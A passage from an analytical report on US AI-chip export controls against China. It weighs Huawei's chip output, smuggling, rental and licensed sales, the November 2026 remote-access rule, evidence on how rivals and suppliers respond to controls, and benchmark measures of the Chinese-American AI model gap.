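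Current growth rates don't settle the matter either. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM roughly triples each year between 2026 and 2028, while Nvidia's doubles. Huawei starts about seven years behind on this measure, so by the earlier formula it would draw level in the early 2040s if those rates held. But Nvidia's output would have to grow tens of thousands of times over by then, and Huawei's even more, so at least one of the rates must change long before that.

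There is therefore good evidence that China will lag by about four years through 2030 if the controls stay in place, but only weak evidence for any forecast beyond that. Estimates for a usable Chinese EUV machine run from the early 2030s to beyond 2036, and Huawei will not begin stacking its AI chips until 2030. A working chip from the Shenzhen prototype would be an early sign that China might escape the density limit, though SMIC would still need many reliable machines to make millions of such chips.

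## Smuggling, rented computing and licensed sales

Chinese developers use American-designed chips as well as Huawei's. They buy the American-designed ones with or without a licence, or rent them in data centres abroad. A strict control may therefore deny them much less than it appears to.

### What a control really denies

To estimate the effect of a control, start with what Chinese companies would have bought without it, then subtract everything they get anyway:

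compute denied = purchases without controls − smuggled − rented − licensed − stockpiled − extra home production

Suppose Chinese buyers would have bought 100 units in a year without the controls. With the controls, they smuggle 10, rent 20, buy 10 under licence, use 5 from a stockpile and get 5 more from Chinese factories than they otherwise would have. The controls have denied them the other 50.

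The first term is the hardest to estimate, and the others are easy to count twice. If a company in Malaysia buys chips under false pretences and rents them to a Chinese developer, the same chips may appear in both an estimate of smuggling and an estimate of rental. Buyers also switch routes. Closing off the 20 rented units might deny developers only 12, because they would replace the other 8 through smuggling or licensed sales.

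### Smuggled chips

The largest recent estimate comes from Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips.

Much of their data is private, but they also argue from public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap proves little by itself, because Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. The category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies can buy freely.

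The prices are better evidence, because servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average had jumped that year. Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion worth of AI servers reached China this way in 2026. But customs figures don't show whether a shipment had a licence, and the United States began to allow some sales that year.

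$11 billion buys about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. If they were all only as powerful as the H100 of 2022, they would add 220,000 H100-equivalents. If they were as powerful as the average chip Nvidia is making in 2026, they would add about 860,000, which is close to Huawei's entire output for the year. The total is between 1 and 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

These chips would use less than half a gigawatt, so the public statistics support less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The 1.5-gigawatt figure isn't limited to 2026, and Nanos and colleagues believe that the biggest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which these statistics may miss. Still, the public evidence gives good reason to believe that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but weaker reason to believe that a million have.

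Other evidence supports this but doesn't give a firm total. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judged that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls, partly because the history of export controls gives every reason to expect it. Prosecutions are harder to interpret, because a government that catches more smugglers may be facing more smuggling or looking harder for it. Either explanation could apply to three smuggling cases in March 2026, which the newsletter AI Central takes as proof that enforcement "leaked at every seam".

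### Rented, licensed and stockpiled chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries let genuine data centre operators keep operating if they otherwise followed the rules. Rental is hard to measure because no chip crosses the Chinese border. An analyst has to find the data centre, estimate its size, and learn who the tenants are and how much of it they use. Satellite images help in estimating the size, but they do not show who the tenants are.

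Rented chips are also easier to cut off than smuggled ones, a difference that a total in H100-equivalents doesn't show. The United States can press the owner of rented chips to end a lease, while a smuggled server in China keeps working until it breaks.

Under the January rule on licensed sales (Federal Register, 2026), a company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American users. The seller must also show that the sales won't take factory capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that it doesn't rent the chips to anyone the United States wants to exclude. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could send China up to 500,000. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100 and has more memory, so these would be equal to 500,000 H100-equivalents, more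 than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Actual sales may be far lower, because they need approval in Washington and willing buyers in China.

The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 memo, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describes the new policy as replacing strict exclusion with managed access. That makes enforcement more complicated, because officials have to track the chips they allow through as well as stop the rest.

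Companies can build stockpiles by buying chips before a rule changes. In 2025, IFP's *The H20 Problem* warned of a pending sale of more than 1.3 million H20 chips, worth over $16 billion, to Chinese technology companies. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the export limits then in force. It does about 15 percent as many calculations per second as an H100, so the whole order would have matched only about 200,000 H100s. But it has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100, which makes it good at running finished models. The government restricted the H20 before Nvidia could complete the order, so the figure reflects Chinese demand rather than chips delivered.

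| Route | Best figure | Method | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | At least $11 billion in 2026; over 1.5 gigawatts in all | Trade statistics and private supply data | Ordinary and licensed servers in the same statistics |
| Rental abroad | No firm total | Would need data centre sizes and tenant lists | Who uses the chips |
| Licensed H200 sales | At most half of American volume | Legal limit | How many China has received |
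| Stockpiles | Over 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 | Reported orders | How many arrived before the restriction |

The first, third and fourth rows come from Nanos and colleagues, the Federal Register and IFP, respectively. The rows can't meaningfully be added together because they mix yearly amounts with totals, and orders with deliveries.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

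The first rule covers rented computing. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, even through an intermediary. A data centre also needs a licence to take on such customers after it has the chips. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show users of online shops and social media.

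Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

A developer that used 760 H100s for three months, at 40 percent of their top speed, could do about 2 × 10^24 calculations. The largest training runs now exceed 10^26, over 40 times as many. The limit therefore rules out training a leading model at any one site without a licence. A developer might spread its rentals over many sites, each below the limit, but the rule counts data centres together if operators have networked them to work as a unit. Unconnected sites would be of little use for one large training run, though they could still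 run finished models for customers.

Under the second part, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Commerce Department can add other countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

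The third part deals with chips that a Chinese company designs and a foreign factory makes. Foundries and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data centre chip unless they could show that it wasn't. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show that when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. The rule targets the kind of order through which TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei.

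Data centres that already rent a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide case by case and could refuse nearly everyone, or they could approve rentals from large American cloud companies, which would make the rule a way of managing Chinese access.

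The rule also leaves at least one large gap. It controls exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

Businesses reacted before officials had decided any licence applications. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already ordered. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. A supplier that can't tell which customers it can safely supply may drop all of them, so at first the rule could block more sales than its text requires. The effect may fade once lawyers work out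 which deals are still allowed.

### Blacklisting companies by name

A week after releasing the rule, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) identifies the main target as Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that both the American and Singaporean governments were investigating. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

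Megaspeed and the six other companies face the same licence terms as Huawei did in 2019. The stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing includes no statement that any diversion took place. The listing is therefore evidence of what officials suspect, and does not by itself justify counting Megaspeed's purchases in an estimate of smuggling.

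The case also shows how slowly this tool can work. ChinaTechNews reports that the investigation began in 2024 and that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the listing came 17 months later. In that time, a buyer could easily install its chips and set up another company.

A list of named companies misses new ones. In September 2025 the bureau published a rule that extended listings to the affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it for a year that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, officials have to name affiliates one at a time, as they did with Huawei's. The licence requirement for the five countries partly solves this problem because it applies to new companies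 as well as established ones.

The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would put tracking technology in exported chips, AI Central reports. This would help officials notice a server that had moved from Malaysia to China, but it wouldn't help them notice a Chinese customer remotely using a server in Malaysia.

### Two futures for the compute gap

The possible effect of enforcement depends on how much Chinese computing power comes through these routes. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares two American policies. It measures the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are.

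In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the large US cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5-fold if China struggles to expand its own chip production, or to 3-fold if China succeeds.

In the strict scenario, the United States enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap doubles from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5-fold if it grows quickly.

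To make the ratios easier to compare, the table sets American computing power at 100 in each year. The last column uses the earlier formula to convert each ratio into a lag, assuming that American computing power doubles every year.

| Year and policy | Chinese production | Gap | Chinese compute (US = 100) | Lag in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, transactional | – | 7-fold | 14 | 2.8 years |
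| 2027, strict | – | 12-fold | 8 | 3.6 years |
| 2030, transactional | Weak | 5-fold | 20 | 2.3 years |
| 2030, transactional | Strong | 3-fold | 33 | 1.6 years |
| 2030, strict | Weak | 17-fold | 6 | 4.1 years |
| 2030, strict | Strong | 5-fold | 20 | 2.3 years |

By Rhodium's figures, Chinese companies would have about 40 percent less computing power in 2027 under the strict policy than under the transactional one. This implies that a large part of the computing power they could use that year depends on American decisions about rental, licences and enforcement. Chinese factories can't make up such a loss within a year, because adding memory and chip production takes much longer.

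By 2030 they might. Strong production adds about 14 units to the Chinese total under either policy, and strict enforcement removes about 14 units at either level of production. The two cancel out, so the gap is 5-fold with both strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, and also with neither. Enforcement largely determines the gap in the first years, but Chinese production later matters as much. Once the United States has closed the other routes, Chinese production is the main thing left that can change the gap. The 14 units are approximate, since a rounded 3-fold gap could mean anything from 29 to 40 units.

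Strict enforcement would add nearly two years to China's lag in 2030 if Chinese production is weak, but only about nine months if it is strong. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in output through 2030, which fits the weak case better. Rhodium Group combines each policy with both levels of production, so its scenarios don't show whether a strict policy would itself make Chinese production grow faster.

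Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. But it argues that even the transactional policy requires the government to stop smuggling and unregulated rental first. A Chinese developer has little reason to accept an American cloud company's conditions if it can rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia with less scrutiny.

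### Are leaky controls futile?

The argument that export controls are futile is that AI chips are small for their value and pass through many resellers, and a buyer who can't import them can rent them. Officials have to stop every route because a developer needs only one. If investigators take two years to blacklist one network, others can replace it in the meantime. The controls would then cost American companies sales without keeping the chips from anyone.

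Critics also point to the chips China can make itself. In an opinion article, The Washington Times (2026) calls chip denial "more like a speed bump than a roadblock", because companies can run trained models on weaker chips if they have enough of them. If so, the controls still cause a delay, and the argument weakens the case for permanent exclusion more than the case for the controls. It also depends on China having enough weaker chips, which is doubtful for the next few years because Huawei is short of memory.

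Smuggled chips are a poor substitute for an open market, which answers the first argument. The $11 billion of servers in the trade statistics for 2026 is less than the $16 billion that Chinese companies were ready to spend in 2025 on a single order of deliberately weakened chips. Smugglers must pay middlemen and risk losing a shipment, and their customers can't easily ask Nvidia to repair a faulty rack. A company can rely on such a supply for a few thousand chips, but hardly for a data centre with hundreds of thousands.

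David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that leaders at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. They might exaggerate the shortage to win government support or excuse a disappointing model. But if the controls were futile, these companies could buy the chips they needed and would have little to complain about. Feith supports the controls but thinks their enforcement has drifted.

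How much a leak matters depends on what the government wants to prevent. An army that needs a few thousand chips to design weapons or analyse intelligence can get them from a supply of 200,000, so the controls have probably already failed to prevent such uses, and catching half the smugglers wouldn't change this. A country that wants to match American companies in training and running the largest models needs millions of chips, so closing any route reduces its capacity, even if officials never close them all.

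## How the rival and the exporting industry respond

Even a control that nobody evades can become less effective over time, because it changes how companies and governments behave. When an American chipmaker has to leave the Chinese market, its Chinese competitors gain customers they could not have won on quality, and they improve by serving them. The Chinese government sees the danger of relying on foreign suppliers and spends more on replacing them. Buyers who fear the next restriction start testing local parts early. The American company also loses revenue that it might have spent on research, so its progress may slow while its Chinese competitors speed up.

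The earlier formula for a changing lag shows how strong these responses must be to cancel a control. Suppose a control sets the rival back by *D* years at once, but the responses raise b/a, the rival's pace relative to the leader's, by an amount *r*. After *t* years the rival's lag is D − r × t years longer than it would have been without the control, so the benefit is gone after:

break-even time = D / r

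If the control sets the rival back two years and b/a rises from 0.9 to 1, the benefit lasts 20 years. If b/a rises to 1.4, the benefit lasts four years, after which the rival is closer to the leader than it would have been without the control. A backlash can therefore occur but be too slow to matter. Economists have good evidence that rivals respond to restrictions, but almost none on the size of *r*.

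### French cotton behind a blockade

Some of the best evidence that protection can build an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) uses the wars' disruption of trade as a natural experiment. Direct trade across the Channel largely stopped, and smugglers brought British yarn to the Continent by roundabout routes. Northern France, the region closest to Britain, therefore gained much more protection than the south, for reasons unrelated to its spinners' skill.

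A few years of protection had effects that lasted for decades. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than the others and still had more of it long after the war. Their industry also produced more per inhabitant into the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. An earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2014), reports that in 1850 France and Belgium had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries that the wars had not protected.

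The blockade gave French spinners a market protected from British yarn, and they already had British machines and workers, an advantage Chinese chipmakers lack. American restrictions on chips also give Huawei a protected market, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply that market.

The study also compares regions within the French Empire, so some of the northern gain may have come from money and workers that would otherwise have gone south. Juhász cautioned against using her results to argue for protection today. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily, and that the argument really only works for countries behind the frontier. China is behind the frontier in chips, and export controls are meant to stop the movement of technology and people she described.

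### Chinese companies after an American restriction

A more direct test comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported goods in any of the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories. The sample covers about 10,400 companies between 2000 and 2013.

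| Outcome for companies that had imported restricted goods | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
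| Sales | −3.4% |

The rule denied Chinese companies many of the goods, since other countries replaced only part of what the companies lost. The companies then did more research, much of it unrelated to the missing goods. Private companies accounted for most of the increase.

Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of similar goods rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, on a base of about 0.02, or roughly 90 more applications a year across the 1,321 suppliers. The tax records that identify these suppliers begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that tried to replace American goods and failed may have disappeared by then, which would make the response look more successful than it was.

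The evidence that importers increased their patenting is stronger than the evidence that they increased their research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. Another method, which required complete records for every company, left several of the estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Officials also chose which products to spare partly by considering whether other countries could supply them, so the two groups of products were not random.

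This is still good evidence that companies respond to denial with more research. It doesn't establish that China caught up faster as a result, because the comparison is between Chinese companies, and the affected ones may have hired engineers away from the others. Patents also measure effort better than ability. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the response lasted or made the companies substantially more productive.

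### When China did the restricting

China limited rare-earth exports in 2010 after a territorial dispute with Japan. World prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and relaxed the limits.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries that depend heavily on rare earths with industries that don't. Outside China, companies applied for many more patents on ways to use less of these metals or replace them, beyond the general growth of patenting in their industries. Exports from the dependent industries also grew faster. For an industry one standard deviation more sensitive than average, the gain was 0.35 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with 2002–2009, which adds up to about 3 percent more exports over eight years. China's own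 dependent industries, which had plenty of rare earths, had no similar gain.

In Alfaro and colleagues' trade model, this new technology offsets nearly all the economic harm to other countries. But those countries still depend on China, which controls about 60 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of processing. China's return to normal exports in 2015 probably helped it keep that position, since any new mine elsewhere had to compete with cheap Chinese supply.

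Companies reduced their need for the restricted material much faster than anyone learned to replace the supplier. Something similar seems to be happening with chips. Chinese developers soon found ways to get more from each processor, while Chinese toolmakers are still years away from a usable EUV machine.

### Lost sales and research budgets

American suppliers lose business when their customers are blacklisted. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined 156 American companies with Chinese customers that the US government added to its export control lists between 2010 and 2022. Within 20 days of an announcement, the supplier's share price fell on average 2.5 percent further than market movements would explain. The average company lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion.

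The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, compared with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. They dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these would pass the goods on to listed companies. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers found no significant number of new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the lost business.

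Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, so we can't tell from their study whether the leader slowed down. Capital spending, the closest thing they measured, did not fall significantly. They suggest that the controls forced short-term cuts without changing the companies' long-term opportunities.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares research spending and patent filings in the two years before and the two years after a control, using the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares. After the Huawei listing of 2019, affected and unaffected companies both increased their research spending by about 30 percent. Patent filings rose by 21 percent among the affected companies and 12 percent among the others. After the chip controls of October 2022, affected companies raised research spending by 68 percent,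 compared with 27 percent for the rest.

The second comparison is weak evidence about the controls' effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after they began. The controls applied to AI chips and the tools for making them, so the affected companies were also the ones that profited most from the AI boom. Schumacher lists the boom as one of four possible explanations, along with government subsidies, close ties to innovative customers and the companies' large market shares. Without the controls, the companies' research spending might have risen even more.

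The sample also favours healthy companies, since Schumacher used the index as it stood in September 2024, which left out any company that had shrunk too much to belong by then. The 2019 comparison is more informative because it predates the boom, and it also shows no fall in research. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that research budgets did not shrink, but not that the controls cost the companies nothing.

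The three big American makers of chipmaking tools, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, saw revenue grow faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 through 2024, according to a CSIS analysis summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). This was probably because Chinese factories bought tools early to get ahead of new export controls. So some of that revenue came from purchases that would otherwise have been made in later years, and several toolmakers expected Chinese purchases to fall.

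Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business but did not run short of money. In May 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that the company had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, up 85 percent in a year. At that rate, the $12–15 billion it earned from H20 chips in China in 2024 equals about two weeks of sales. As long as customers elsewhere will buy nearly every chip Nvidia can make, losing the Chinese market has little effect on its research.

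For now, the claim that controls reduce funding for the leader's research has much less support than the claim that they stimulate the rival's research. That could change if demand weakens. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost market share could undermine American chip companies over time by reducing the revenue they need to develop the next generation of technology. American satellite makers found that losing a market hurt much more during a slump.

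### Would China have done it anyway?

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that a national chip fund began investing in 2014 and that the industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, called for breakthroughs in chip design and packaging. The main American chip controls came years later. If so, only the extra effort that the controls prompted counts against them.

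It is hard to isolate how much effort the controls added. China's chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion, or 44 billion less than it did. That difference is only a rough estimate of the controls' effect, because the second round closed a few months after the Huawei listing and the controls may have influenced that round too. Without the controls, the government might have slowed its spending after some of the fund's early investments disappointed.

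It is also hard to tell from market shares how much the controls helped Chinese toolmakers. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reports that these companies had less than 15 percent of their home market before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The timing suggests that the controls helped, but in December 2025 the Chinese government also began requiring factories that want approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. The requirement could be a response to the controls or the next step in a plan from 2015.

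Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study and is a critic of the controls, concedes in *Back & Forth 5*, a CSIS debate, that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how strong this backlash is. His opponents, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, accept that controls can encourage China to design products without American technology, but argue that China would have advanced faster without the controls.

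Chinese factories' purchase records could narrow the disagreement by showing when each factory began testing a domestic tool. If testing jumped within months of each American rule, and mainly for the types of tool that the rule covered, the controls would be the likely cause. A steady rise across all types would suggest that the older plans were the cause. But factories may also replace unrestricted tools because they expect further restrictions, so this comparison could understate the effect of the controls.

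Economists could also compare factories just above the 128-layer limit for flash memory in the October 2022 rules with factories just below it, much as Liu and colleagues compared restricted and spared products. They would need to look at yields and output as well as patents, because a factory may file many patents and still make few working chips.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Some critics of the controls want China to stay behind but think selling it chips would work better. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), a commentary published three months after the first broad chip controls, argued that the United States should "keep China dependent on U.S. technology" and cut off access when necessary. It called the ability to deny chips "a powerful advantage whose value is growing exponentially". In this view, the 2022 controls wasted that advantage because they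 gave China a strong reason to make its own chips before the threat of a cutoff had reached its full value.

Huang made the commercial version of this argument for years, until he resigned in November 2026 (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, The Straits Times, 2026). He wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American hardware and thought the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won otherwise. He said that before the ban "we had about 95% market share" and "were competing just fine" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, Associated Press, 2026). The argument isn't wrong just because Nvidia stood to gain billions from the policy he favoured.

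According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to make Chinese companies dependent on good but not leading chips, so that they would not bother to develop their own. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold them a single H200 because the Chinese authorities would not let them buy.

Brookings offers several reasons for the refusal. Chinese officials have often accepted worse service in the short term to build a domestic industry. In the early 2000s they kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while UnionPay, a Chinese network, caught up. Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction in China until 2024. Officials also care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model, and they think Chinese companies can manage with domestic chips.

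China learned to distrust American licences. The United States reversed its restriction on the H20 chip after three months, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy it. A developer that builds its software around an American chip can lose its supply whenever American policy changes.

Nvidia held 34 percent of China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei held 28 percent, according to figures from the market research company IDC cited in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Brookings therefore goes too far when it concludes that American companies now have "exactly zero market share" there. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Most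 were probably not H200s, since Nvidia had sold none there by mid-May. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported in July that Chinese chipmakers together had passed half of the market.

A fall from 95 to 34 percent is still a huge loss, and it is evidence against both sides. FDD argued in 2025 that Beijing would never let the United States turn sales into leverage, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports this. Even if the United States lifted all its chip controls, the Chinese government could reserve the home market for Huawei. But China's plans alone had not displaced Nvidia, which kept its dominant share for years after the chip fund and Made in China 2025 began. This may be because no Chinese company had a comparable chip, or because officials saw little danger in buying American ones until the United States stopped selling them.

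The dependence strategy might have worked in 2022 but may no longer be available. It would also have given Chinese developers the best chips for every year spent waiting for the right moment to cut off supply, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that sales before 2018 earned American companies revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

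### Retaliation, and why allies drop out

A rival can also get a control lifted sooner by retaliating, even if it hasn't learned to make the technology itself. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in late 2024, around the time the United States tightened its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of six rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Girishankar and Borman report that the Trump administration then reversed some of its chip restrictions in return for easier access to rare earths. They worry that China will come to see the controls as negotiable.

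American allies have another reason to abandon an embargo, because their companies gain when American ones leave. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers of the blacklisted Chinese companies earned more after the listings, and that the effect was stronger for suppliers in allied countries. ASML, for example, sold more lithography machines to Chinese companies for several years before the Dutch government restricted its exports.

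*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a study for the technology policy think tank ITIF, models a complete end to American chip sales to China. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain $62 billion of that, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. The actual controls are far narrower, so the real sums are smaller, but the results suggest that an embargo by one country at first mostly benefits companies in friendly countries.

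American makers of chipmaking tools have lost less business in China to foreign competitors than import shares suggest. According to the Internet Governance Project, the American share of China's imports of these tools fell from 23 to 9 percent in ten years, while imports from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore grew. But total imports rose almost fivefold to $51.1 billion, so the value of American shipments roughly doubled. Some American toolmakers also have factories in Singapore, and customs records count the tools made there as Singaporean.

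An allied government that joins the controls gives up these sales and risks retaliation, as Japan found with rare earths in 2010. It has even less reason to join if it thinks Washington may trade away its own restrictions.

American companies that have already lost sales may respond by pressing for stricter rules abroad. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would push allied governments to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the bill, cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory maker, is one of its main backers. Micron would benefit if Chinese memory makers such as CXMT could no longer buy advanced tools from Japan or the Netherlands, while Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would lose some of their best customers.

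## Measuring the AI gap and how much of it the controls caused

Judging the chip controls requires knowing how far Chinese AI models trail American ones and how far they would trail without the controls. Analysts can measure the actual gap, though their 2026 figures ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months. They can only estimate what the gap would have been without the controls.

### What tests of the models show

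Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from four months to 14. The score of any single model is much less certain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, scored 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. That interval puts it anywhere from about a year behind to almost level at the end of 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then works out each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures:

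probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Using this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

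The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks than for narrow tasks.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October, and Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index.

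These percentage gaps don't convert to months, and they shrink as both sides approach full marks. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent, so DeepSeek's model made four times as many mistakes despite trailing by only three points. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

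### Why the tests can mislead

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes the gap look too small. V4 Pro was about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own published results, but eight months behind according to CAISI. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public.

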